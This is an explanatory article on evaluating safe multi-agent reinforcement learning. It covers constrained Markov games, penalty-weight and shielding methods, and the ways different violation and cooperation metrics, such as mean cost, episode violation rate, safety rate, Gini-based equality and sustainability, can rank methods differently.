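# Evaluating safe multi-agent reinforcement learning: constraint violations, cooperation measures and benchmark design in n-player games

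## What is safe multi-agent learning, and what should a test of it show?

Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn simultaneously, by trial and error, to earn reward while obeying constraints on their behaviour. A constraint might forbid warehouse robots to collide, keep drones within a band of altitudes, or require every member of a group to contribute to a common pool. The field combines safe reinforcement learning, which mostly studies one agent in a fixed environment, with multi-agent reinforcement learning, which mostly studies reward alone. This combination adds a difficulty, because the safety of one agent's action can depend on what the others do at the same moment. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two cars that both decide to cross an unprotected junction,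 unaware of each other, when either decision would be harmless on its own.

### Agents, costs and budgets

An agent is a learner that observes its environment, acts and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a probability for each action in each situation. The policies of all agents together form the joint policy. Agents learn over many episodes, each of which is one run of the environment from start to end. At each time step in an episode, every agent acts, the environment changes, and the agents receive rewards. An agent's return is the reward it collects over an episode. Agents learn by adjusting their policies so that actions that led to a high return become more likely.

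When an agent breaks a constraint, the environment issues a cost, a non-negative number kept separate from the reward. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a suite of simulated robot tasks, issues a cost when a robot touches a pillar, enters a hazardous area or displaces a fragile vase. A designer could instead subtract a penalty for these events from the reward, but would then have to decide in advance how many completed deliveries make up for one displaced vase. With a separate cost, the designer directly sets a budget, the largest expected total cost per episode that a policy is allowed.

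The usual formal model is the constrained Markov game. As Gu and colleagues define it, the game has a set of n agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, and a rule that gives the probability of every next state from the current state and the joint action (the actions of all agents at that step). It also has a reward function and, for each agent, one or more cost functions with a budget for each. With a single cost function Cᵢ and budget dᵢ per agent, the aim is to find the joint policy π that solves

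```
maximise    J(π)  = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]
subject to  Jᵢ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Cᵢ(sₜ, aₜⁱ) ] ≤ dᵢ    for every agent i
```

Here sₜ is the state at time step t, aₜ is the joint action, aₜⁱ is agent i's part of it, and E is the average over random outcomes. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, gives later steps less weight. For an episode of fixed length, one can drop γ and add up the terms unweighted.

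A joint policy that meets all of these inequalities is feasible, but it can still commit violations, because the budget limits only the average cost. Suppose the budget is 1 and each violation adds 1 to the cost. A policy that commits no violations in nine episodes out of ten and ten violations in the other has an expected cost of 1, so it is feasible. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of constraint from instantaneous ones, which must hold at every time step. A torque limit on a robot arm is instantaneous if exceeding it once can ruin the motor. The choice between the two kinds changes what counts as success. Under an expected-cost constraint, the best policy may use its whole budget, so some violations during a test do not by themselves show a fault.

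In Gu and colleagues' version of the model, each agent's cost function depends only on the state and that agent's own action. Other agents affect the cost indirectly, by changing the next state. Gu and colleagues regard this as realistic, and it probably is for a car that runs a red light and causes dangerous traffic a little later. It fits the junction example less well, because the crash results from two simultaneous actions, and neither car's cost function can reflect it until a step later, when both cars are already in the junction. A shared constraint, whose cost depends on the joint actions of several agents, needs a cost function that includes all those actions, and someone then has to decide which agent to assign the cost to.

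The other feature is that all agents share a single reward function R. Gu and colleagues study fully cooperative tasks, where this is natural. Often, though, each agent has its own reward function, and "maximise return" is then no longer a single objective, because a change that raises one agent's return may lower another's. Game theory, which calls agents players, provides concepts for analysing such cases.

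### Stag-Hunt and its equilibria

In Stag-Hunt, two players simultaneously choose whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching the stag requires both players, but either can catch a hare alone. *Think Smart, Act SMARL!* (Chatterji and Acar, 2024), one of the main experimental papers on shields for several learning agents, ranks the payoffs. A player's payoff is highest when both hunt the stag, second highest when the player hunts a hare while the other hunts the stag, equal to that or lower when both hunt hares, and lowest when the player hunts the stag alone. The payoffs below follow this order, with the row player's listed first in each cell.

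| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 5, 5 | −1, 3 |
| Hare | 3, −1 | 2, 2 |

A Nash equilibrium is a joint policy from which no player can gain by changing only its own policy. Both playing Stag is an equilibrium because a player who switches to Hare gets 3 instead of 5. Both playing Hare is another because a player who switches to Stag gets −1 instead of 2. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each player chooses Stag 60% of the time, the same proportion Chatterji and Acar state for their version. Against such a partner, Stag yields 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 1 = 2.6 on average and Hare yields 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 2 = 2.6, so neither choice is better.

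Several equilibria can exist because the best action depends on what the other player is likely to do. Stag is the better reply only if the partner plays Stag more than 60% of the time. Learning agents tend to begin with near-random play, and against a partner who picks each action half the time, Stag yields an average of 2.0 and Hare 2.5. Early experience therefore pushes both learners towards Hare, and once both play it, neither gains by switching alone. In Chatterji and Acar's experiments, an episode consists of 25 rounds. With the payoffs above, two agents stuck on Hare would each get a return of 50 per episode, compared with 125 each if both hunted stag.

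In a social dilemma, agents who each pursue their own return can end up with an outcome that is worse for all of them than another they could have reached. Stag-Hunt is a mild case because cooperation sustains itself once established. In the harsher public goods game, each of two players holds 2 coins and either keeps or invests them; a factor f multiplies the invested coins, and the players split the result equally. With f = 1.5, the players get 3 coins each if both invest and 2 each if both keep. If only one invests, the investor ends up with 1.5 and the other player with 3.5. Keeping is the better choice whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is for both to keep, although both would prefer to invest together. The conflict arises only for f between 1 and 2, because investing wastes coins below 1 and benefits even a selfish player above 2.

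### How the methods work

Researchers mostly compare constrained optimisation, which builds a limit on constraint violations into the learning rule, with shields, which check the policy's actions before they reach the environment.

MAPPO-Lagrangian, one of two algorithms that Gu and colleagues introduced, belongs to the constrained-optimisation family. It extends MAPPO, a widely used multi-agent method that improves policies in small steps. The algorithm keeps a penalty weight λ for each constraint, and the agent learns from its reward minus λ times its cost. Under the general rule given by Kushwaha and colleagues, λ changes after each round of learning by a small multiple of the measured cost minus the budget, and it never falls below zero. With a multiple of 0.1 and a budget of 1, a measured cost of 3 raises λ by 0.2, and a later cost of 0.5 lowers it by 0.05. This pressure is soft because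 λ rises only after the agent has gone over budget, though it keeps rising for as long as the agent stays over. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that, early in training, their fixed five learning steps per update can be too few to solve the constrained problem exactly.

Their other algorithm, MACPO, restricts each policy update instead. The agents update one after another in random order. Each looks for the policy with the highest estimated return among those that stay close to its current policy and have an estimated cost within budget. The policies must stay close because each agent estimates its future cost from data it gathered while the others followed their old policies. Gu and colleagues prove that the possible error in this estimate grows with the sum of all agents' policy changes, so it stays small if every agent changes its policy only a little. From this they derive a guarantee that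 return never falls and every cost stays within budget at every iteration. However, the guarantee applies only to an idealised procedure. The working algorithm replaces exact quantities with approximations and can produce an infeasible policy, in which case it needs a recovery step that lowers the cost. No such guarantee can cover the start of a run that begins with an unsafe policy, which Gu and colleagues permit.

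A shield is a component that blocks unsafe actions, or makes them less likely, before the agent acts. In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) build hard shields. They write the safety requirement in a formal logic, combine it with a coarse model of the environment, and compute in advance which joint actions could lead to an unsafe state. During learning, the shield allows safe joint actions and replaces unsafe ones, changing as few agents' actions as possible. In their example, two agents, blue and orange, stand in neighbouring cells of a corridor. Blue stays put and orange tries to move left into blue's cell. The shield makes orange stay as well and gives it a penalty of −1, so that it learns not to try. The protection is only as good as the coarse model. Computing one shield for all agents also takes work that grows exponentially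 with the number of agents, so they also offer a version with several shields, each covering part of the state space.

Probabilistic shields reweight actions. Given an estimate of P(safe | state, action), the probability that an action is safe in the current state, the shield multiplies the policy's probability for each action by that estimate and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

```
π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s)
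```

P(safe | s) is the average safety of the original policy in state s. Suppose a car would cross or wait with equal probability, where crossing is safe with probability 0.2 and waiting is certainly safe. The average is 0.6, so the shielded car crosses with probability 0.5 × 0.2 / 0.6, about 17%, and waits otherwise. The dangerous action is now rarer but still possible. Chatterji and Acar consider this an advantage during training because the agent can still learn from its mistakes. If an action's estimated probability of being safe is zero, the shield removes the action altogether, as a hard shield would.

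### Safe in what sense, and when

In the collision examples, safety means avoiding harm. Chatterji and Acar use the word more broadly, for the satisfaction of any probabilistic constraint, including compliance with a norm of cooperation. The two meanings can conflict. In Stag-Hunt, Hare is the safe action if safety means avoiding harm to the agent itself, because it always yields at least 2, while Stag can yield −1. But one of Chatterji and Acar's shields marks Hare as the unsafe action.

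When the norm is "cooperate", measures of safety and cooperation overlap and may coincide. Chatterji and Acar score safety in this game by giving Stag a value of 1 and Hare a value of 0, so the average safety score is the share of decisions in which agents play Stag. Reporting both a safety score and a cooperation rate for this experiment would therefore present the same finding twice. The two measures can differ when the constraint is to avoid collisions, because cars can avoid every collision while one of them never lets the other through.

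Kushwaha and colleagues define the goal of safe reinforcement learning as satisfying constraints during both training and deployment. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues note in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that ordinary reinforcement learning does not guarantee this in either phase. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues point out that a penalty for collisions does not protect agents while they learn, because agents have to try unsafe actions to discover the penalty. Their hard shields aim to prevent every unsafe state during training. A method that uses a penalty weight may produce an equally safe final policy after thousands of collisions during training.

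Those collisions matter less in a simulator, where they do almost no harm, than in the real world. Ji and colleagues observe that most training still takes place in simulators, though they expect more of it to move into the real world. A policy that behaved well under a shield may have learned to avoid unsafe actions, or it may still attempt them and rely on the shield to correct them. A tester can distinguish the two only by running a trial with the shield off, and so has to state whether the shield was on.

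### What a test should show

A test of safe multi-agent learning should first show whether each agent satisfied its constraints. If two agents each have a budget of 1 and their expected costs are 0 and 2, the average cost is within budget, but the joint policy is infeasible because the second agent exceeds its budget.

A test should also show whether the agents completed the task. In ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' corridor task, an agent earns a reward of 10 for reaching the cell at either end. Two agents that never move will never collide, but they will also earn nothing. Measuring only safety would not distinguish this pair from one that completes the task without colliding.

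Lastly, a test should show how benefits and burdens are shared among the agents, an issue that doesn't arise with a single agent. Suppose blue, on the left, tries to move right while orange tries to move left. The shield can prevent the crash by turning blue round, so that both go left, or by turning orange round, so that both go right. Either correction changes one agent's action, so the rule of least interference doesn't determine which to use. If the shield always turns the same agent round, that agent may never reach its goal, even though there are no collisions and the total reward may look good.

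## How are constraint violations counted?

Testers measure constraint violations from the cost c(k,i,t) that the environment issues to agent i at time step t of episode k. With 4 agents, 100 episodes and 50 steps per episode, there are 20,000 costs, most of them usually zero. Papers reduce these to one or two figures in different ways. Some average the costs, some count the episodes or agents with any violation, and some report only the worst time step. The choice of figure can change which of two methods ranks higher.

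### Average cost

The measure closest to the constrained Markov game is the mean episode cost, which the tester compares with the budget. Gu and colleagues state their constraints this way, and the robot tasks of Ji and colleagues issue the costs it needs. For K test episodes and n agents, without discounting:

```
mean cost of agent i            C̄ᵢ = (1/K) Σₖ Σₜ c(k,i,t)
mean cost per agent-episode     C̄  = (1/n) Σᵢ C̄ᵢ
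```

Each agent's budget applies to the first line, but some papers report only the second. *Co2PO* (Patel and Truong, 2026) presents a method in which agents post warnings to a shared memory when they predict danger. The paper follows the convention of SafePO, a benchmark suite built on Ji and colleagues' environments, which averages the cost over agents at each step, sums these averages over the steps, and compares the total with a single budget for the team. This makes a single agent that is over budget harder to detect in a larger team, because an agent with a cost of 8 adds 4 to the average of a team of two but only 0.5 to that of a team of 16.

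Dividing by the number of steps as well gives the cost per agent per step. This helps when episodes differ in length or simulators use different step lengths. If two robots overlap for half a second, a simulator with steps of 0.1 seconds records 5 violating steps and one with steps of 0.01 seconds records 50. The episode cost rises tenfold although the robots did the same thing, while the cost per step hardly changes. The cost per step is still misleading if steps within an episode have unequal lengths, as they do in *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where agents act at irregular intervals. One would then have to weight each violation by its duration.

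The mean cost also depends on the value the designer assigns to each violation. In Wang and colleagues' navigation tasks, a collision adds 10 to the cost. In their running task, where several agents jointly control a simulated cheetah, each step spent too close to a wall adds 1. A mean cost of 5 per episode therefore corresponds to one colliding step every two episodes in the navigation tasks, but five steps too close to a wall every episode in the running task. Readers need to know these values to compare mean costs from different environments.

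Wang and colleagues also plot a training score that subtracts both a task penalty and a safety penalty. The score helps show whether learning is progressing, but it doesn't measure safety. If the penalty is 10 for each step with a collision, a score of −30 could come from agents that collided in three steps but otherwise did the task perfectly, or from agents that never collided but spent a long time far from their targets.

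### Shares of episodes and shares of agents

Counting violations does not require deciding how heavily to penalize each one. The episode violation rate V is the share of episodes in which any agent commits any violation. The safety rate S is the share of agent-episode pairs in which the agent commits none. Below, 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

```
V = (1/K)  Σₖ    1[ c(k,i,t) > 0 for some agent i and some step t ]
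S = (1/nK) Σₖ Σᵢ 1[ c(k,i,t) = 0 for every step t ]
```

Wang and colleagues use the first measure, over 100 evaluation episodes by default. The second goes back at least to *MAMPS* (Zhang, Bastani and Kumar, 2019), which presents a shield for teams of robots and measures the safety rate over 500 episodes. The shield simulates what would happen if the robots braked, and overrides only those robots that need it. *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2025) uses the same measure for its algorithm, Def-MARL, testing each trained policy from 32 starting conditions. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (Guo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also uses this measure.

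Both counts ignore how long a violation lasts, so an agent that touches an obstacle for one step counts the same as one that stays in contact with it until the episode ends.

Testers often want to know whether the agents finished the task too, since agents that do nothing may never violate anything. Here the counting unit matters again. For MAMPS, Zhang and colleagues counted the agents that reached their goals separately from the safe ones, so an agent could crash and still add to the goal figure. Guo and colleagues count an agent as successful only if it stays safe and also reaches its goal. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, apply the same condition to the whole team, which gives the safe-success rate:

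```
safe-success rate = (1/K) Σₖ 1[ task completed in episode k, and no violation in it ]
```

One cannot calculate how often agents complete a task safely from separate rates for completion and safety. In Zheng and colleagues' transport task, three agents push a package around an obstacle. With MAPPO-Lagrangian, the penalty-weight method described earlier, they reached the goal in 33.9% of episodes and avoided contact in 33.4%. If the two outcomes were independent, both would occur in about 11% of episodes. The measured figure was 7.0%, so the package hit something more often in episodes where it reached the goal than in those where it didn't.

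A reader also can't calculate a team's success rate from the success rate for individual agents. In one of Guo and colleagues' three-agent tasks, 87.3% of agents stayed safe and reached their goals. The whole team could have succeeded in anywhere from about 62% of episodes, if no two agents ever failed together, to 87.3%, if all three always failed together.

### One record, three rankings

Suppose a tester runs each of two methods for 100 episodes of 50 steps, with 4 agents, a cost of 1 per violation and a budget of 1 per agent per episode. Under method A, all four agents violate the constraint for 10 steps in each of 10 episodes, and the other 90 episodes have no violations. Under method B, one agent commits a single violation in each of 40 episodes.

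| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations in total | 400 | 40 |
| Mean cost per agent-episode | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Cost per agent per step | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| Episode violation rate | 10% | 40% |
| Safety rate | 90% | 90% |

Of the 400 agent-episode pairs, 40 are unsafe under A (4 agents in 10 episodes) and 40 under B (1 agent in 40 episodes), so the safety rates are equal. A's episode violation rate is a quarter of B's, but its mean cost is ten times as high.

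Both methods are feasible on these figures. Each agent under A has a mean cost of exactly 1.0, and under B an agent's mean would be 0.4 even if it committed all 40 violations. A only just meets the budget, though. Each of its agents has a cost of 10 in a tenth of episodes and 0 in the rest, so with 100 independent episodes the standard error of an agent's mean is about 0.3, and the true expected cost could easily be above the budget.

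Which method is safer depends on how the harm arises. If any violation forces someone to halt the warehouse and inspect it, A causes 10 stoppages and B causes 40. If the harm builds up with time, as it does with exposure to heat or radiation, A does ten times as much harm as B. The tie in the safety rate isn't a fair compromise between these two answers, because the safety rate measures neither stoppages nor exposure.

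The example is extreme in a way that is easy to state exactly. An episode with a violation contains at least one unsafe agent and at most n. If u is the share of unsafe agent-episode pairs, that is, 1 − S, it follows that

```
u  ≤  V  ≤  min(1, n × u)
```

With u = 10% and n = 4, the episode violation rate must lie between 10% and 40%. A is at the lower end because its agents violate constraints in the same episodes, and B is at the upper end because its agents do so in different episodes.

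The range of episode violation rates compatible with a given safety rate widens as the team grows. Zhang and colleagues trained a Def-MARL policy with 8 agents and tested it with 32, 128 and 512 at the same density. The safety rate fell only slightly, from 99.8% to 99.6% to 99.5%, but the share of episodes with a violation could be as high as 6.4% for 32 agents, 51% for 128 and 100% for 512. With 512 agents, a safety rate of 99.5% means that between two and three are unsafe in an average episode. If agents failed independently, about 92% of episodes would contain a violation. If the unsafe agents had instead collided in pairs, and the collisions were independent, about 72% would. The risk to an individual agent did stay low as the team grew, and for many purposes that is the right thing to measure, but someone who needs the whole swarm to finish without an incident would want the episode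 violation rate.

The name "violation rate" can mislead because papers define it differently. Patel and Truong define it as the share of episodes whose cost, averaged over agents, exceeds the budget. In A's ten bad episodes this cost is 10, so A's rate is 10%. In B's forty bad episodes it is 0.25, below the budget of 1, so B's rate is zero. B therefore has the lower rate by this definition, but A has the lower rate by Wang and colleagues' definition, 10% against 40%.

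### The worst moment

If every violation has a cost of 1, a minor collision counts the same as a severe one. To record severity, the environment has to return a graded cost, such as how deeply two objects overlap, and the tester has to decide whether to add up the depths or keep the largest.

Zheng and colleagues keep the largest. They write the constraint in signal temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on how a system behaves over time, such as "the package never touches an obstacle". Such a requirement has a robustness value ρ, the margin by which an episode satisfied it. For requirements that must hold throughout, ρ is the smallest margin at any step. If the package's closest approach to an obstacle was 4 cm, ρ is 4; if it overlapped the obstacle by up to 6 cm, ρ is −6. Where the constraint has several parts, each with its own margin gⱼ, the smallest of them counts:

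```
violation at step t    v(t) = max(0, −minⱼ gⱼ(sₜ₊₁))
episode cost           C    = maxₜ v(t) = max(0, −ρ)
```

A learning algorithm needs a cost at every step, but the peak violation is known only when the episode ends. Zheng and colleagues therefore set each step's cost to the amount by which it raises the worst violation so far. If the overlap over five steps is 0, 2, 5, 3 and 6 cm, the costs are 0, 2, 3, 0 and 1, which add up to the peak of 6, whereas the overlaps themselves add up to 16. The costs are not discounted, so a bad collision late in the episode counts as much as an early one.

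A peak does not measure duration, so one step at 6 cm counts the same as a hundred steps at 6 cm. In training, once the package has overlapped an obstacle by 6 cm, staying there adds no further penalty. If one part of a constraint is in metres and another in vehicles, the smallest margin also depends on how the designer scaled them.

Zheng and colleagues use more than the peak violation to compare methods. They report both the share of episodes without an overload and the time spent above the limit in a traffic task, where agents meter the flow of cars into a central zone with limited capacity. In all their tasks, the rival methods trained on the violation at each step, while SafeDiSTL trained on increases in the peak, so comparing raw training costs would have meant comparing summed violations with peak violations. The share of episodes without any violation avoids this problem, because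 the sum of the violations is zero exactly when the peak is zero.

### When the probability comes from the shield

The MAMPS paper calls its safety rate a "probability of safety", although it is a fraction that Zhang and colleagues observed in test episodes. A probabilistic shield, of the kind that Chatterji and Acar use, produces a probability of safety in a different sense. It is what the shield's model predicts for a policy π before anything has happened:

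```
P(safe | s, π) = Σₐ π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a)
```

For the car at the junction, where crossing is safe with probability 0.2, the value is 0.6 before the shield reweights the actions and about 0.87 afterwards. A tester can average these values over the states the agents visit and report the average as a safety score.

The score uses the same estimates that the shield used to adjust the policy, so if crossing is really safe with probability 0.1, both the adjustment and the score are wrong, and the score alone doesn't reveal the error. Comparing the predictions with outcomes can reveal it, because roughly 87% of the decisions that the shield rates at about 0.87 should turn out safe. The score also applies to only a single decision. If a car faces ten such junctions in an episode and the outcomes are independent, it gets through all ten safely with probability 0.87 to the tenth power, or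 about 25%. If another paper reports a per-episode safety rate of 90%, the comparable figure is this 25% rather than 87%.

### What a budget on the average allows

Method A meets its budget although all its agents spend a fifth of every tenth episode in violation. To see how much a budget guarantees, suppose that every violating step costs at least 1. An agent's expected cost is then at least as large as the probability that it violates the constraint at some point in the episode, and so

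```
P(agent i commits a violation in an episode) ≤ dᵢ
```

With a budget of 0.05, an agent can be unsafe in at most 5% of episodes, and a team of four in at most 20%. With a budget of 1, the inequality gives an upper bound of 100%, which rules nothing out. An agent that commits exactly one violation in every episode satisfies the constraint, even though its episode violation rate is 100% and its safety rate is zero. Readers therefore need to know the budget to interpret a claim that "all methods satisfied the constraint".

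The expectation also averages over starting situations. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, for single agents, that a constraint on the expected cost over all starting states allows some of those states to be unsafe. They instead required safety from every starting state where it is achievable. If one of ten equally likely starting positions always leads to ten violations and the others lead to none, the policy still meets a budget of 1, but an operator who happens to start the robots in the bad position gets ten violations every time. With several agents, the starting situation includes where all the others are, so there are many more combinations, and the average can conceal rare bad ones.

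In their Def-MARL paper, Zhang and colleagues reject average cost as the measure of safety and instead require zero violations by every agent at every step. In principle, a budget of zero for average cost imposes the same requirement, since costs are never negative and can average zero only if violations have probability zero. But this budget makes training unstable. The measured cost can never fall below zero, so a penalty weight can increase but never decrease, and as it grows, each violation causes a larger update to the policy.

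They avoid this with an auxiliary number z, an upper bound on the task cost (the quantity the agents minimise, such as their distance from their targets). For a given z, the policy minimises the larger of the worst constraint value and the task cost minus z. If that maximum can be brought to zero or below, some policy violates no constraints and has a task cost of at most z. The algorithm searches for the smallest such z. Because z is subtracted rather than used as a multiplier, a large z doesn't inflate the updates.

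Testers still have to count violations for methods that are supposed to have none, because the agents rely on learned estimates of the worst future violation, and these contain errors. Zhang and colleagues compensate with a safety margin. In a task where three agents line up, compared with using no margin, the largest margin they tried raised the safety rate from 93.4% to 100% and the mean task cost from 0.102 to 0.127. Guo and colleagues prove that their controller keeps every agent safe at all times, but the proof assumes continuous time, and their simulator moves in discrete steps. This mismatch and limits on what each agent can observe left violation rates of up to 2%.

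### Excesses that cancel during training

So far the averages have run over the episodes of one finished policy. A study of safety during training has to add up costs over many successive policies, and here an excess in one round can disappear behind a saving in another. Suppose the budget is 1 and the policies from four training rounds have expected costs of 0, 2, 0 and 2. There are two ways to total the excess:

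```
signed total       Σₖ ( J_C(πₖ) − d )         = −1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 0
total of excesses  Σₖ max(0, J_C(πₖ) − d)     =  0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 2
```

Here J_C(πₖ) is the expected cost of the policy in round k. Training was within budget by the signed total, even though half the policies were infeasible by the other measure. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) draw this distinction for single agents in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*. Their constraint regret, the violation accumulated over all of learning, takes the maximum inside the sum, so a cautious round can't offset a dangerous one. For methods that use a penalty weight, however, they could bound only the signed total.

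The reason is visible in the update rule for the weight λ. With η for the small multiple in that rule, and as long as λ doesn't hit zero,

```
λ after K rounds = λ at the start + η × (signed total)
```

With η = 0.1 and a starting weight of 0.5, the four rounds above move λ to 0.4, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. The weight ends where it began, as it would have if the costs had stayed at 1 throughout instead of swinging between 0 and 2. A proof that λ remains bounded therefore applies only to the signed total. It does guarantee that a policy drawn at random from the four has an expected cost of 1. But training doesn't work that way, and the agents ran both of the infeasible policies.

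Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) proved in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that a penalty method can also control the total of excesses if it includes a regularising term that makes the successive policies converge. Their simulations show that this total differs in practice, and not only in worst-case analysis, from the total that lets savings cancel excesses. Both papers concern a single learner. With several learners, one agent's saving can also offset another's excess within the same round, and a tester who wants to rule that out has to take the maximum with zero separately for each agent.

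Even the total of excesses is computed from each policy's expected cost. It would therefore be zero for method A, whose expected cost equals the budget, although its bad episodes cost ten times the budget. Applying the maximum to each agent-episode separately gives average excesses of 0.9 for A and zero for B.

Few empirical papers report a training total of either kind. Patel and Truong come closer than most by reporting the peak cost, the highest mean cost at any checkpoint during training. On tasks where simulated bodies must move without breaking a speed-related safety limit, their method's average peak was 231, against 2 for MAPPO-Lagrangian, and its final cost was 12.3 against 1.5. They defend the early violations as a trade-off for faster learning, which is reasonable in a simulator. But readers can't tell from a peak whether the cost stayed high for one checkpoint or for half of the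 training run. Both figures also come from separate test episodes in which the agents don't explore at random, so they exclude the violations that occurred while the agents were learning.

Patel and Truong's main measure, feasible return, is the best return at any checkpoint whose mean cost was within budget. A high feasible return shows that training produced a good policy within budget at some point, but it reveals little about the final policy. MAPPO, which ignores costs, has a mean feasible return of 866 on these tasks and a mean final cost of 525.

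### One collision, one entry or two

All these formulas use the cost record as input, but papers rarely specify how they count collisions between agents in that record. When two robots touch, the environment can log one event for the pair or one violation for each robot.

The MAMPS paper counts collisions in one measure and the robots involved in them in another, and both are valid. The penalty that the robots learn from is summed over pairs, with each pair counted once, so a collision between two robots is penalized as much as a collision between a robot and an obstacle. The safety rate treats a robot as unsafe if it is too close to any other robot or any obstacle, so a collision between two robots makes two robots unsafe, while a collision with an obstacle makes one unsafe.

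The choice of what to count can change how methods rank. If one method causes 6 collisions between two robots and another causes 8 collisions between a robot and an obstacle, each in a different episode, the first method has fewer accidents (6 against 8) but more unsafe agents (12 against 8). In a pile-up, counting colliding pairs can give a higher total than counting unsafe agents, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of robots. Four robots that all touch one another count as 4 unsafe agents but 6 colliding pairs.

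The choice of which agents to charge also changes how many collisions a budget allows. Suppose a team of four robots has a budget of 1 per episode, with cost averaged over agents, and two of the robots touch for one step. If the environment charges 1 to each of the two, the team cost is 0.5, and the budget allows two such steps per episode. If it charges only one of them, the team cost is 0.25 and the budget allows four. If it treats the collision as a breach of a shared constraint and charges all four, the budget allows one. Two papers that both report "a budget of 1" may therefore differ fourfold in how many steps of contact they allow.

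## How is cooperation measured in n-player games?

In *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) found that when all agents share one reward, researchers measure cooperation by the total reward or by how often the team succeeds. When each agent has its own reward, the total still matters, but it doesn't show whether one agent collected everything, whether a few agents did the work for the rest, or whether the group could have done much better. Du and colleagues found that papers on such games agree on reporting the total return but have little consensus on how to measure cooperation itself.

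### Five players and a common pool

The public goods game described earlier shows how the measures come apart once it has more than two players. This time, five players have one coin each to invest or keep. Players who invest are called cooperators and the others defectors. If xᵢ is 1 when player i invests and 0 otherwise, k is the number of cooperators, and f is again the factor that multiplies the invested coins, then

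```
return of player i    Rᵢ = 1 − xᵢ + (f/5) × k
sum of all returns    W  = 5 + (f − 1) × k
```

At f = 2.5, a player who invests gives up 1 and gets back 0.5, so keeping the coin is always better for that player. The other four gain 0.5 each, so the group as a whole gains 1.5. The same conflict exists for any f between 1 and 5.

The two basic measures are the cooperation rate, which is the share of decisions in which agents choose the action labelled cooperative, and social welfare W, which is the sum of all agents' returns. The table gives both for f = 2.5, along with an equality score, defined below, that is 1 when all returns are the same.

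| Cooperators | Cooperation rate | Social welfare | Each cooperator gets | Each defector gets | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 5 | – | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 20% | 6.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 40% | 8 | 1 | 2 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 60% | 9.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 80% | 11 | 2 | 3 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 100% | 12.5 | 2.5 | – | 1 |

Welfare rises steadily with the cooperation rate, but equality doesn't. Equality is perfect when everyone invests and when nobody does, and it is almost the same with one cooperator as with three. A lone cooperator gets 0.5, half of what they would have had if nobody had invested.

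In a repeated game, even the cooperation rate and welfare together don't determine who cooperates or when. Suppose the cooperation rate over many rounds is 60%. The same three players might invest every time, the players might take turns investing three at a time, or all five might invest together in 60% of rounds and keep their coins in the rest. Welfare averages 9.5 per round in all three cases. But if the same three players always invest, they average 1.5 each while the defectors average 2.5, whereas in the other two cases everyone averages 1.9.

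Some papers would also report different cooperation rates for these patterns. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) tests a method in which agents adjust one another's rewards to encourage cooperation. In its two-player experiment, the cooperation rate is the share of rounds in which both players cooperate. If this measure were extended to five players by requiring all five to invest, the fixed roles and the turn-taking would both score 0%, and the third pattern would score 60%. Two players who each cooperate at random half the time would score 50% by the share of decisions and 25% by the share of rounds. Readers therefore have to check which measure each paper uses before comparing figures across papers.

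### Efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace

The most widely used set of outcome measures comes from Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*. They argued that no single number can adequately track a group whose members have partly conflicting interests, and they proposed four. Their environment, the commons game, is a grid in which agents collect apples. Apples regrow faster where more uncollected apples are nearby, and a patch that agents strip bare stays bare until the episode ends. An agent can also tag another with a beam, which removes it from the game for 25 steps. For n agents and an episode of T steps, the measures are

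```
efficiency        U = (1/T) Σᵢ Rᵢ
equality          E = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ Rᵢ)
sustainability    S = (1/n) Σᵢ tᵢ
peace             P = (1/T) Σₜ (number of agents not tagged out at step t)
```

Here tᵢ is the average time step at which agent i collects a positive reward. Efficiency, sustainability and peace are averaged over episodes. The fraction in the equality formula is the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. With three cooperators at f = 2.5, six pairs of players have returns that differ by 1. The double sum counts each pair twice, so it equals 12, and E = 1 − 12 / (10 × 9.5), or about 0.87.

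The four measures moved in different directions as Perolat and colleagues trained their agents. At first the agents moved almost at random, apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was close to its peak. After about 900 episodes, the agents had learned to harvest so fast that they could exhaust the apples by about step 500 of an episode, and at the low point they collected less than half as many as when they had acted at random. From about episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their original levels, but peace kept falling because the agents had learned to tag one another, which stopped the tagged agent from harvesting for 25 steps. When Perolat and colleagues disabled tagging, the learned policies were much less sustainable.

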